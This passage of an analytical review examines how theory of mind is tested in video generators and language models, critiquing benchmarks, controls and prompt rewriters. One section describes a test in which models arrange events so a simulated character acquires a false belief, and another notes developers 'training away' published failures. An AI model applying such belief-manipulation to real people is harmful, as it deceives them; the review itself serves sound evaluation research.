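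*MindWorldBench* doesn't explain these conflicts or report how many clips either analysis used. The conflicts don't show that the main results are wrong, but the overall accuracy scores are better evidence than the pair results, even though pairs are the stronger kind of test.

### Stating a belief and leaving it to be inferred

In the box example, the prompt gives the person's desire and belief and leaves out only the action. Peng and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and leave the generator to infer the mental state, for example from a man stretching for a book he can't reach.

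*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes how the two kinds of inference fit together. In one of its animations, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck but walks past it to look behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen people judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building, although it wasn't there that day.

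Their model reaches similar judgements by working backwards with Bayes' rule. Leaving out what the student sees along the way, it is

p(belief, desire | action) ∝ p(action | belief, desire) × p(belief, desire).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is how likely the action is for someone with that belief and desire. Walking past the Korean truck is likely if the student wants Mexican food and thinks it is around the corner, and unlikely if he wants Korean food. So inferring a mental state from an action requires the ability to predict actions from mental states, which the box example tests.

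Baker and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which the student always knows where every truck is, which builds in omniscient bias. This version couldn't reproduce people's joint judgements about beliefs and desires because it couldn't represent a belief that differs from the facts.

If generators worked like this model, one that couldn't turn a stated belief into an action would also struggle to infer beliefs from behaviour. A generator that did well on SVBench and badly on the pairs would then probably be relying on familiar scenes, such as adults comforting children. The published scores can't settle this, because the two benchmarks use different scenes and scoring. A direct test would give a generator the same picture with three prompts:

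| Prompt about a woman who wants the ball | What the generator has to do |
| --- | --- |
| She put the ball in the right box, and somebody moved it while she was out | Infer her belief, infer her action and animate it |
| She believes that the ball is in the right box | Infer her action and animate it |
| She opens the right box | Animate her action |

If a generator passed with the last prompt but not with the one that states her belief, animation couldn't be the main problem.

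Language models predict a character's behaviour much more accurately when the character's mental state is stated. When Gu and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about what the character knew, its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state made little difference. The models could usually work out the belief and use it, but often didn't unless the prompt stated it.

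A reminder isn't always enough. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that a reminder raised a small Llama model's accuracy on the same stories from 28.9% to only 63.2%. Brief extra training on answered questions from related stories brought it to 69.7%.

Most video generators failed even though the zero-action prompt stated the character's belief. One possible remedy is to have a language model work out the action before the generator animates it. *Mental World Modeling* (2026) applies a similar idea to predicting people's decisions in stories told through text, images or video with sound. Its system tracks the characters' mental states alongside the physical scene, and experiments with eight models based on language models indicated that this was essential for predicting decisions. For video, the gain would depend on how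 many failures come from choosing the wrong action rather than from being unable to show the right one.

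## Tests in which the model must act: coordination and social norms

A language model that plays a game or does household jobs with a partner has to interact with that partner, whereas a video generator only determines what Sally does. The language model can predict its partner correctly and still make the wrong move.

### Always rock

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models measure the wrong thing. The tests measure literal theory of mind, which Riemer's team score by comparing a model's predictions with what its partner actually does. For functional theory of mind, they use regret, the reward a model misses by not playing as well as possible against that particular partner:

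regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the model's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward that the best strategy would have earned.

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. Suppose the move is rock, and a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

| What the model plays | Average reward | Regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
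| Always paper | 1 | 0 |
| Rock, paper and scissors equally often | (0 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | 2 |

LLaMA-2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had always played the winning reply to its own prediction, its regret would have been 0.048 per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, about what it would get by choosing at random. A simple program that learned from earlier rounds had a regret of 0.083.

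Mixing the three moves evenly is sensible against a clever stranger, because no opponent can exploit it, but it makes no sense after an opponent has played rock fifty times in a row. Predicting another rock at that point takes no insight into anyone's mind, though, so the 96.8% is also weak evidence of theory of mind in the ordinary sense.

Bad predictions can't be the whole problem. When Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, what the partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.238. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, predicted the partner's move correctly only 63.7% of the time, yet its regret was just 0.074. If it had followed its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.544.

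*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three reasons a model might report others' mental states well but act on them badly. It may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the other's beliefs without using them to choose an action. The mistakes LLaMA-3 made after being told the answer fit the third explanation best, though difficulty keeping track of a long prompt may also explain them.

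Some models play better when they have to predict first, which supports the second explanation. GPT-4.1 did so in the inspection game described earlier, but so did Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though it predicted badly. Sohail and colleagues found that players who switched moves more often tended to earn more, so asking for a prediction may have helped Gemini by making its play less repetitive.

Newer models no longer have this trouble with simple opponents. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against fifteen programs, each with a habit that an attentive player could exploit, and compared the results with those of 411 people who had played the same programs. The strongest models won more often than people did and beat more complex programs. Wang's team also searched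 for short programs that imitated each player's choices. The best one for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits than the best one for people.

Riemer and colleagues also consider the objection that prediction is sometimes enough. A negotiator might ask a model what the other side will accept, then decide for herself what to offer. The researchers agree that literal theory of mind is enough for such uses, but reply that accurate predictions don't show whether a model is ready to negotiate on her behalf. The objection also applies to video generators. A generator has to predict and show what Sally would do, but it doesn't choose actions of its own, so poor results in games would not count against it.

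### Partners who know different things

A model can play against a partner that always plays rock without tracking that partner's beliefs. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts language models in a simulated house where each agent knows something that the others need. Most of the 300 tasks involve three agents.

1. An AI agent writes a goal, such as putting a picture frame on a certain cabinet.
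2. Each agent in the house receives private information. One may know where the frame is and another which cabinet is the right one. Each also has rooms that it can't enter.
3. The agents can send only a few messages, and in 57% of tasks they can write only to certain partners.
4. In a control run, every agent receives all the secrets. If the agents still fail, Juneja and colleagues reject the task, since the problem must lie in something like moving objects around.
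5. The models then attempt the task with the secrets kept private. They get twice as many turns and messages as in the control run.
6. Afterwards, each agent answers a question about what another agent knows.

The goals use an operator K for "knows that". An agent knows a fact if it has seen it or received it in a message. For example,

K_A(K_B(the bowl is on the table))

means that A knows that B knows that the bowl is on the table. Goals contain up to three of these operators, one inside another.

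For the main score, a task counts as complete once the objects are in the right places, whether or not A has learned anything about B. The "knows that" operators in the goal only supply the questions asked at the end. An agent that opens the fridge and tells nobody has done the physical part of the task, even if the goal also requires a partner to know that the fridge is open.

In one failed task, only the first agent knew which kitchen cabinet the picture frame belonged on, and it couldn't enter the kitchen. Each agent could send only one message. The first agent worked on other jobs until turn 16, when it named the right cabinet. By then, the second agent had guessed the wrong cabinet and sent the third agent there with the frame. It was too late to move the frame. The first agent had not anticipated that its partners would guess without the information. Juneja and colleagues examined 40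 failures and attributed 37 to similar problems, such as withholding a fact or asking a partner to work in a room it couldn't enter.

Seven models were tested three times on each task, with a standard set and a hard set. The table gives averages across all seven.

| | Standard set | Hard set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the task, single run | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Answered the belief questions correctly, single run | 19.1% | 45.0% |
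| Completed the task in all three runs | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Answered correctly in all three runs | 6.1% | 16.4% |

The headline result is that no model completed any hard task in all three runs, while the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. This compares a strict measure with a lenient one. If successes were independent, a model that completes 5% of tasks in a single run would complete only about one in 8,000 in all three (0.05³ = 0.000125), so the zero adds little information beyond the low average. Comparing the 5.2% average with 45.0% is fairer and still shows a large gap.

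But the gap appears only on the hard set. On the standard set, the models completed tasks about as often as they answered the questions correctly, and the two Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions. Three models had missing runs, which Juneja and colleagues counted as failures. Without those three models, the standard averages are 27.9% for tasks and 26.7% for questions, so there is still no gap.

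The way the hard set was made helps explain the difference. The AI agent that wrote the tasks worked from examples, and tasks that current models had failed made up 90% of the examples for the hard set and 80% for the standard set. These examples were selected for failed actions, not for wrong answers about beliefs, so they would tend to lower the action score but not the belief score. The questions on the hard set also seem to have been easier, because the models' accuracy on them was more than twice as high. The percentages are consistent with only 40 tasks in each set, so chance may also have contributed.

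The control run rules out tasks that are impossible even with full information. Such tasks made up 51% of the total when Juneja and colleagues left this step out. But the control isolates theory of mind less cleanly than they suggest, because revealing all the secrets also removes the need to search for objects, ration messages and plan around other agents' delays. A model could understand what its partners don't know and still fail because it ran out of turns.

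### Agreeing on a word without talking

The agents in the house could send a few messages, but *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) allowed none. Two copies of a model each play a character with a job, see the same four words, and win if they choose the same word. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people converge on without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious.

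In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows, and both players know which situation they are in.

| Who knows the other's job | Expected word | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Stitches | It suits both jobs |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can go only by her own job, and the tailor knows this |
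| Neither | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either job |

The words are the same in all three situations, so a model can't win in all of them by always choosing the word that suits its own job, or by always choosing the word that suits both. Ullman's transparent-bag test works the same way.

Rocca and colleagues tested fourteen models on ten scenarios. Each model played every scenario in all three situations with three different instructions, for a total of 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's job. When neither did, even Gemini struggled unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models agreed on the expected word in only 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew. Two players choosing at random would do so in one game out of sixteen. The usual mistake was that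 the informed player ignored the other's ignorance, as when the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches".

Some players correctly described what each side knew but still chose different words, which is another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

Gemini's lead may be partly due to the design. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the correct answers were the words it judged to suit both jobs. Each model also played against a copy of itself, and two copies may agree because they have the same tendencies, without either reasoning about what the other knows. Pairing different models would make this less likely.

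The answer key is also debatable when neither player knows the other's job. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". If the surgeon reasons the same way, both win, but Rocca and colleagues would class the match as accidental. They haven't yet tested people, so nobody knows whether human players would settle on "bicycle".

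### Giving Sally a false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reverse the Sally-Anne test. The model is told what Sally should end up believing and has to arrange events so that she believes it. It can't tell her anything, and can only move people and objects or change an object's settings.

One goal is for Olivia to believe that the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The solution takes three steps:

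1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

If the model moves the laptop before sending Olivia away, she sees the move and the plan fails. Some goals combine up to three of these problems, or involve what one character believes about another's beliefs.

Slater and colleagues gave six models 600 tasks, set in places such as a hospital and a hotel. Forty people recruited online did fifteen tasks each. Each task also had a version in which the models read a story and answered questions about it, and they passed only if they got every question right. The table shows pass rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. It leaves out two older models that almost never passed when they had to act.

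| | Answering questions | Acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | Not tested | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Of these four models, the best at answering questions was the worst at acting. If Slater and colleagues had asked only questions, the four would have looked about equally good. GPT-5 had no such gap between answering and acting. In 74 cases it passed the action test but failed the matching questions, so a test of action isn't always harder.

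This is better evidence of a gap than the hard set in *EnactToM*, because each model faced matching versions of the same problems and nobody had selected the ones where models' actions failed. But acting also requires planning several steps ahead, so the gap may not come from theory of mind. The simulated world is also simple. Characters go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they have seen, so a model could solve the tasks as logic puzzles by keeping a list of who was in which room.

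The comparison with people is less exact because the human participants dragged pictures around a screen, whereas the models worked in text. The participants also had to pass two practice tasks to take part. Their results varied less between settings than GPT-5's did, which suggests that GPT-5 relied more on the details of the wording.

### Choosing a fitting action in a video

These games all specify the goal, but in everyday life people also have to work out what a situation calls for, which depends largely on norms. *EgoNormia*, a test by Rezaei and colleagues, shows a vision-language model a short video filmed from one person's point of view. The model chooses what that person should do next from a list of actions, each paired with a justification.

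Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, object that people have no such list in real life, and that thinking of suitable actions is a large part of the skill. The people they asked to review *EgoNormia*'s answers often disagreed with those answers, mainly because they gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For a clip of somebody mowing a lawn, *EgoNormia*'s answer is to rake up the grass clippings, but Li and colleagues' annotators thought the person should finish the strip, perhaps slowing down near the edge.

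Their own benchmark has 1,420 clips, 190 of them annotated by people and the rest by a language model. The model being tested receives frames from about five seconds of video and proposes its own actions. In the fullest version of the task, it must also link each action to a reason and each reason to something visible. In the lawn scene, its answer might cite uncut grass straight ahead, give the reason that stopping halfway would leave the strip unfinished, and propose to keep mowing.

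The score compares the response with the annotators' and combines three parts:

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3).

A measures how well the proposed actions match the annotators', F does the same for the visible facts, and S measures whether the model attached the right facts and reasons to the right actions. The formula multiplies the three parts, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero, unlike in SVBench.

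GPT-5.2 did best of the twelve models, scoring 0.385 out of 1. Its score was lowest for actions (0.368) and highest for facts (0.423). Qwen3-VL-8B gave a nearly right response to a clip of a badminton game in which the person filming has picked up the shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. The model recognised the game but proposed serving over the net.

These scores are low, but people did no better. Three people each watched 30 of the clips and named one action for each, and their answers scored an average of 0.257 for similarity to the annotators' actions. Models limited to one action scored between 0.281 and 0.386 on the full set of clips. Li and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, and it doesn't show that the models understand norms better than people do. A more likely explanation is that the score depends on similarity to a written list, and a person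 can name a good action that isn't on it.

Two trained annotators independently labeled the same 20 clips. Their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which was best. A test that accepts any reasonable action therefore has a more reliable answer key than one that accepts only the best one.

Models do better when asked to judge a written description of conduct. Li and colleagues cite research in which language models sometimes matched or outperformed people at classifying, explaining or predicting moral judgements about written cases. This is closer to literal theory of mind, since the model reports what people would think of an action that somebody else has proposed.

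The right action is often to wait. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 8,000 questions about first-person videos, stopping each clip at a chosen moment so that the model couldn't see what came next. If a stranger has only begun to raise a hand, for example, the correct answer about what the stranger wants may be that there isn't enough evidence yet. When there wasn't enough evidence, models still named a specific intention 26% to 51% of the time, depending on the type of model.

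The best score was 93.6% for noticing visible cues, such as who was looking at what, and 68.8% for questions about how to respond. A complete response required judging correctly whether to step in, what kind of action to take and exactly what to do or say. No model got all three right more than 14.7% of the time. Part of the drop comes from requiring three correct judgements at once. A model that got each one right 68.8% of the time would get all three right in 33% of cases if its mistakes were independent. The rest of the drop suggests that models often get one part of a response right and another part wrong.

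### Whose norms

Designers of a norm test need to specify whose norms it tests. Li and colleagues caution that their annotations are judgements about particular situations, and that norms vary with culture, community and time. Hall's personal distances, described earlier, vary in the same way.

Queueing customs also vary. In Cuba, a newcomer often asks who is last, then sits down wherever there is room. Everybody knows whose turn it is, but there is no line. A judge that checks whether the newcomer walks to the back of a line would wrongly fail a clip of this custom, even though the people in it are queueing properly.

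Asking a more varied group of raters doesn't solve the problem if the designers then average their answers. In a made-up example, equal numbers of people in two towns judge whether a newcomer's behaviour at a bus stop is acceptable, and the test accepts any behaviour that at least 70% of them approve of.

| What the newcomer does | Town A | Town B | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stands at the back of a line | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
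| Asks who is last, then sits down | 30% | 90% | 60% |

The combined answer key accepts standing in line and rejects sitting down, which follows Town A's custom. A generator that had learned Town B's custom perfectly would score zero on clips set in Town B. SVBench's low scores for personal space and queueing may partly reflect behaviour that would be normal in some places.

A better test would keep a separate answer key for each population and name the place in the prompt. Researchers could then copy the method of *MindWorldBench*'s counterfactual pairs, using one picture of a bus stop and two prompts that differ only in the town. A generator that showed a line of people both times would pass in Town A and fail in Town B, so it would get no credit for the pair. The keys would have to come from surveys of each town's residents, because a key based on outsiders' impressions could reward a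 stereotype.

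## What else could explain a pass or a failure

A generator that shows a line of people in Town A and a seated crowd in Town B has matched what the residents do. It could have produced the same clips either by inferring what the people at each bus stop expect of one another or by learning which kind of picture goes with each town's name.

### Matching behaviour and matching computation

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman argue that researchers use different standards, which is partly why they disagree about whether language models have theory of mind. A model meets the behaviour-matching standard if it gives the answers that people give. To meet the computation-matching standard, it must also reach those answers by the same kind of process.

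When a person sees an action, they infer a mental state from it by some process. Behaviour-matching requires a model to infer the same mental state from the same action, and computation-matching requires it to use the same process. Most favourable claims about language models rest on behaviour-matching, while most unfavourable ones, such as those based on Ullman's altered stories, concern computation-matching.

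In the mirror test, a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't prove that it recognises itself, or that children who pass are following the same rule.

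There is a good case for behaviour-matching. A film-maker who needs the woman to comfort the girl has no reason to care how the generator produced that result. It's also unclear which human process a model would have to match. Psychologists have proposed that people work backwards from actions to their causes, that they imagine what they would do themselves, and that they read mental states fairly directly from what they see. People also take shortcuts, such as recalling the answer to 7 × 8 instead of working it out.

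The case for computation-matching is that nobody can test every social situation. A developer who trains a model on each published failure will raise the model's score without improving its method. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call this "training away" and warn that outsiders can't detect it in models that a company keeps updating. The method matters a lot for a simulated street where a robot learns to drive, because real pedestrians will do things that no test included.

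They favour computation-matching, but a researcher can get some of its benefits without settling how people think. The researcher needs scenes in which social reasoning and a shortcut lead to different clips, such as a mirror test in which the red dot is on somebody else's forehead.

### Habits that look like inference

The most likely shortcut in the ice cream scene is to copy a pattern from training videos, where adults usually comfort crying children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe a similar problem with stories. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. An experimenter could detect this by having Anne leave the fork in the bedroom and Sally move it to the kitchen. Anne should then look in the bedroom, but a model that relies on where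 forks usually are would predict the kitchen.

Image generators appear to have tendencies of this kind when they depict people. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, suggest that a request for "a woman and a laptop" might always produce a woman typing, and that a child with a book will often be reading it. They give these as illustrations and don't report how often either occurs. They call such an addition a relation hallucination, meaning a relation between two things that the prompt doesn't imply.

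The woman who comforts the girl is also a hallucination if that definition is read strictly, because the prompt says only that she is nearby. SVBench would count the same clip as a pass. The two cases differ because the girl's tears give the woman a reason to act, whereas a laptop doesn't require anyone to type. But a single clip doesn't show whether the generator used that reason.

One control would keep the bench but show the girl happily eating her ice cream. If the woman still kneels down and hugs her, the generator is associating hugs with women and children rather than with the girl's distress. A generator that links tears with hugs would also pass this control, so a harder one should keep the tears but make the woman unable to see or hear the girl, for example by having her face the other way with headphones on. If she still comes over, the generator's output doesn't reflect what she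 can know.

Reproducing what people usually do is sometimes a legitimate way for a model to pass. It is most of what it takes to show a queue correctly, because the norm largely consists of the usual behaviour. It is a much worse substitute for social reasoning in a false-belief task, where the right action depends on what one particular person has missed.

### Prompts that a language model rewrites

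A commercial service may rewrite a prompt before the generator receives it. Several services use a language model for this, according to developers' documentation. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* explains that Gemini can add camera movements, sound effects and further description to a prompt for Veo. The page covers Veo 2, for which rewriting is on by default and users can turn it off. For Veo 3.1, the version used in both SVBench and *MindWorldBench*, the reseller Runware lists the feature as "always active".

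Other companies also rewrite prompts by default. MiniMax's *Create Text-to-Video Generation Task*, a guide for programmers, lists a prompt optimizer that is on by default for its Hailuo generators, and Cloudflare lists the same default for a Hailuo version that starts from a picture. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan2.7-T2V API Reference* describes a language model that rewrites prompts by default and helps most with short ones. The company's earlier *Wan text-to-video API reference*, for Wan 2.6, lists rewriting as a basic feature.

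| Generator | Prompt rewriting | Benchmark that tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veo 3.1 | Always on, according to Runware | SVBench and *MindWorldBench* |
| Hailuo 02 | On unless the user turns it off | SVBench |
| Hailuo 2.3 | On unless the user turns it off | *MindWorldBench* |
| Wan 2.6 | Available | *MindWorldBench* |

Neither *MindWorldBench* nor the main paper by Peng and colleagues mentions whether rewriting was on. This is a serious gap because a rewriter could put back the kind of wording that SVBench's critic agent deletes, such as a description of the woman kneeling beside the girl.

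Rewriting could also cause failures. A language model might add that the woman is gazing at a lake, which would keep her on the bench. In the false-belief scene with the two boxes, it might add that the person opens the right box and takes out the ball, although that box is empty.

An optimizer evidently doesn't guarantee a good score. Hailuo 2.3 came second to last for intention accuracy in *MindWorldBench*, and its optimizer was on unless the researchers turned it off.

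Whether this is a flaw depends on the question being asked. Someone choosing a product will use it with the rewriter, so a test of the whole service suits them. Someone who wants to know what a video generator can infer should test it without the rewriter, or at least read the rewritten text. Google's service returns that text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. SVBench's prompt about the boy and the pen has 23, so it would qualify.

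The most informative method is to run every prompt with rewriting on and again with it off. If the woman comforts the girl only when rewriting is on, the language model supplied the inference. The same check would help with the woman and her laptop. Google's image generators Imagen 3 and 4 also have rewriting on by default, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, so the typing could come from the language model or the image generator.

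### Failing despite the right inference

A generator can also fail for reasons that have little to do with reasoning about other people's minds. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call this being wrong for the wrong reasons. They recommend that researchers list a task's extra demands and add a control for each.

For video, the main extra demand is drawing the action. A hug is hard to animate because two bodies have to touch without merging. SVBench's fifth question catches clips in which the image becomes distorted, but a generator that struggles to draw a hug could also produce a stable clip in which the woman leans forward and never reaches the other person. Asking the generator explicitly for a hug would show whether it can draw one.

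Clip length is another possible explanation, and it's easy to vary. MiniMax's guide lists Hailuo clips of 6 or 10 seconds, and Alibaba's lists Wan 2.7 clips of 2 to 15 seconds. If the woman is still walking when the 6-second clip ends but reaches the girl in the 10-second one, the 6-second clip was too short. If she sits still in both, clip length doesn't explain the failure. The researcher should lengthen the control scenes too, because a longer clip gives a character more time to do the expected thing by accident.

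The character may also do something sensible that the researchers didn't list. *MindWorldBench* sorts each clip by whether it shows the intended action, no action or some other action. A person who believes the ball is in the right box might pick up the box and shake it before opening it. If the clip ends before the box is opened, it counts as some other action and fails, along with clips of unrelated actions such as dancing. People could watch the clips in this category and count how many show a reasonable response to the stated belief. If many did, the test would need to accept more actions as correct.

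### One scene, three prompts

Researchers can tell most of these explanations apart by giving a generator the same picture with three different prompts. For example, the picture could show a girl holding out an empty cup to her father, who has a jug of orange juice and a jug of water in front of him.

- *Action withheld:* He wants her to have a drink and believes that the water is dirty. He should pour juice.
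- *Action stated:* He pours juice into her cup.
- *Belief reversed:* He wants her to have a drink and believes that the juice has gone off. He should pour water.

The stated action works like the control run in *EnactToM*, where the agents received all the secrets. The reversed belief completes a counterfactual pair. The table shows how many clips out of 50 would be correct for each of five imaginary generators.

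| What the generator does | Action withheld | Action stated | Belief reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the father act on his belief | 42 | 45 | 41 |
| Gives children juice out of habit | 42 | 45 | 3 |
| Picks a jug at random | 22 | 45 | 23 |
| Leaves both jugs alone unless told to pour | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Can't draw pouring | 4 | 5 | 3 |

With only the first prompt, the generator that follows the father's belief and the one with a habit would both score 84%. Reversing the belief separates them. The bottom two generators both score low on the first prompt, but only one of them can draw the action when the prompt states it. Only that generator's low score is evidence of a missing inference.

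Even then, somebody should watch the clips, because a father who leaves both jugs alone may be standing still, which would make the scene literal, or he may be sniffing the juice.

The influence of the belief can be put in a single number:

effect = p(juice | he believes the water is dirty) − p(juice | he believes the juice is off).

Suppose the generator that follows the belief shows him pouring juice in 42 of 50 clips under the first belief and 3 of 50 under the second. The effect is 0.84 − 0.06 = 0.78. The generator with the habit might show this in 42 clips under both beliefs, so its effect would be zero. Small differences are weak evidence with so few clips, since each 84% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

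A generator could produce a large effect without social reasoning. In both belief prompts, the father should avoid the drink whose fault the prompt mentions, so a generator could pass by always having him use the other jug. Rewording one prompt to say that he believes only the juice is fresh would catch this. Water is also harder to see than orange juice, so the researcher should add a prompt that has him pour water, to check that the generator can draw it and the judge can recognise it. If the effect is 0.78 with prompt rewriting on and close to zero with it off, the effect comes from the language model that rewrites the prompts.

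*MindWorldBench* includes prompts that withhold the action and prompts that reverse a mental state, but none that state the action. SVBench's prompts are all meant to withhold the action. So neither benchmark can show whether a generator failed to infer the action or failed to draw it.

### Controlling an interaction without inferring it

Evidence about actions stated in the prompt comes from systems that let a user direct the characters. *SocialDirector* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a picture of several people and a prompt that specifies who does what, to whom, and between which seconds. It adds controls to existing generators, which often give an action to the wrong person.

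Liu and colleagues blame what they call attention leakage. In a standard generator of this type, every patch of the video can draw on every word of the prompt, so "cries" may affect the woman as well as the girl. They block the unwanted links by adding a term M to the formula for how much each patch uses each word:

attention = softmax(VLᵀ / √d + M).

V stands for the patches, L for the words and d for the length of the lists of numbers that represent them. M is 0 where a patch may use a word. Where it may not, M is −∞, which reduces the word's weight to zero. The patches that show the woman can then use only the description of the scene and her own instructions, and only at the right time. A further adjustment gives more weight to words such as "leftward", so that she turns to the correct person.

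Three vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about the clips, and the majority answer counted.

| | Right person does the action | Action has the right target | Others stay still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.2 | 72.2% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| Wan 2.2 with SocialDirector | 76.1% | 72.3% | 88.2% |
| Real videos | 75.9% | 72.6% | 90.8% |

The controls helped slightly, and there was little room for improvement because the judges gave the expected answer about real people's actions only 75.9% of the time. Real footage failed 24.1% of the time on that measure, not far below Wan 2.2's 27.8%. Many of Wan's failures may therefore have causes other than the generator.

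None of this requires the generator to work out what anyone would do. The last column even penalizes doing so. If the prompt for the ice cream scene mentioned only that the girl cries, the woman would have to stay still to count as correct, and a generator that had her offer comfort would lose marks. The mask could also make inference harder, because it stops the woman's part of the picture from using the words about the girl's tears, although information about the tears could still reach that part through the rest of the picture.

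In *HelloWorld* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the user presses a button to control when an on-screen character waves, nods or says hello to the viewer, as described in the prompt. The character can seem to have noticed the viewer and decided to be friendly, but the user has chosen both the gesture and the moment.

A mask similar to SocialDirector's limits the words about the greeting to the seconds after the button press. Among clips in which the judge saw an interaction, the mask raised the share with the interaction in the right third of the clip from 36.7% to 81.7% (guessing would give 33.3%). The share of clips with the right gesture hardly changed (42.5% to 41.4%). Good timing is often a sign that one person is responding to another, but here it improved without the generator getting better at showing the gesture or at deciding when one was called for.

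Ouyang and colleagues built their system on LTX 2.3, the model that came last in *MindWorldBench*. Before they changed it, LTX showed the gesture named in the prompt in 42.5% of clips, with the judge choosing from eight options. It scored 11.9% in *MindWorldBench*, where the prompts leave the action out. The scenes and scoring differ too much for the gap between these figures to measure inference. But a generator that often fails to show a wave when asked for one will also fail many tests of social reasoning because it can't reliably produce the action.

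### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can study a model's computation more directly by examining its internal activity instead of its output. Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite a 2023 study in which Jamali and colleagues gave language models stories from research that recorded single neurons in people. The team examined the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. The embeddings contained information about whether a character's belief was true or false, and this information was relevant to the models' answers.

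Hu, Sosa and Ullman call this suggestive. Being able to tell a false-belief story from a true-belief one is less than keeping track of where the marble is and, separately, where Sally thinks it is. A stricter test for that would have four steps:

1. Write stories in which the marble's location and Sally's belief vary independently, so that each is sometimes the box and sometimes the basket.
2. Train one simple program to read the marble's location from the embeddings, and another to read Sally's belief.
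3. Try both programs on new stories. If the second is accurate even when Sally is wrong, the model encodes her belief separately from the facts.
4. Change only the numbers that carry the belief, and check whether the model now predicts that Sally will look somewhere else.

The last step is needed because a model may contain information that it never uses. Even passing all four steps wouldn't show that the model reasons as people do, but it would rule out the possibility that it tracks only where things are.

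SVBench and *MindWorldBench* offer nothing comparable for video generators, because both score only the finished clips. The method should also work on open-source generators, because anyone can read and alter their internal numbers, as Liu and colleagues did with the links between words and patches. The prompt would have to leave the woman's belief unstated, for example by saying that somebody moved the ball while she was out. If the prompt said that she believes the ball is in the right box, a program could find that belief in the numbers that encode the sentence, before the generator had inferred anything. The researcher would also need to check the numbers for the video patches, not just those for the words. If the patch numbers encoded the woman's belief and she still opened the wrong box, the generator would have inferred the belief but failed to show her acting on it.
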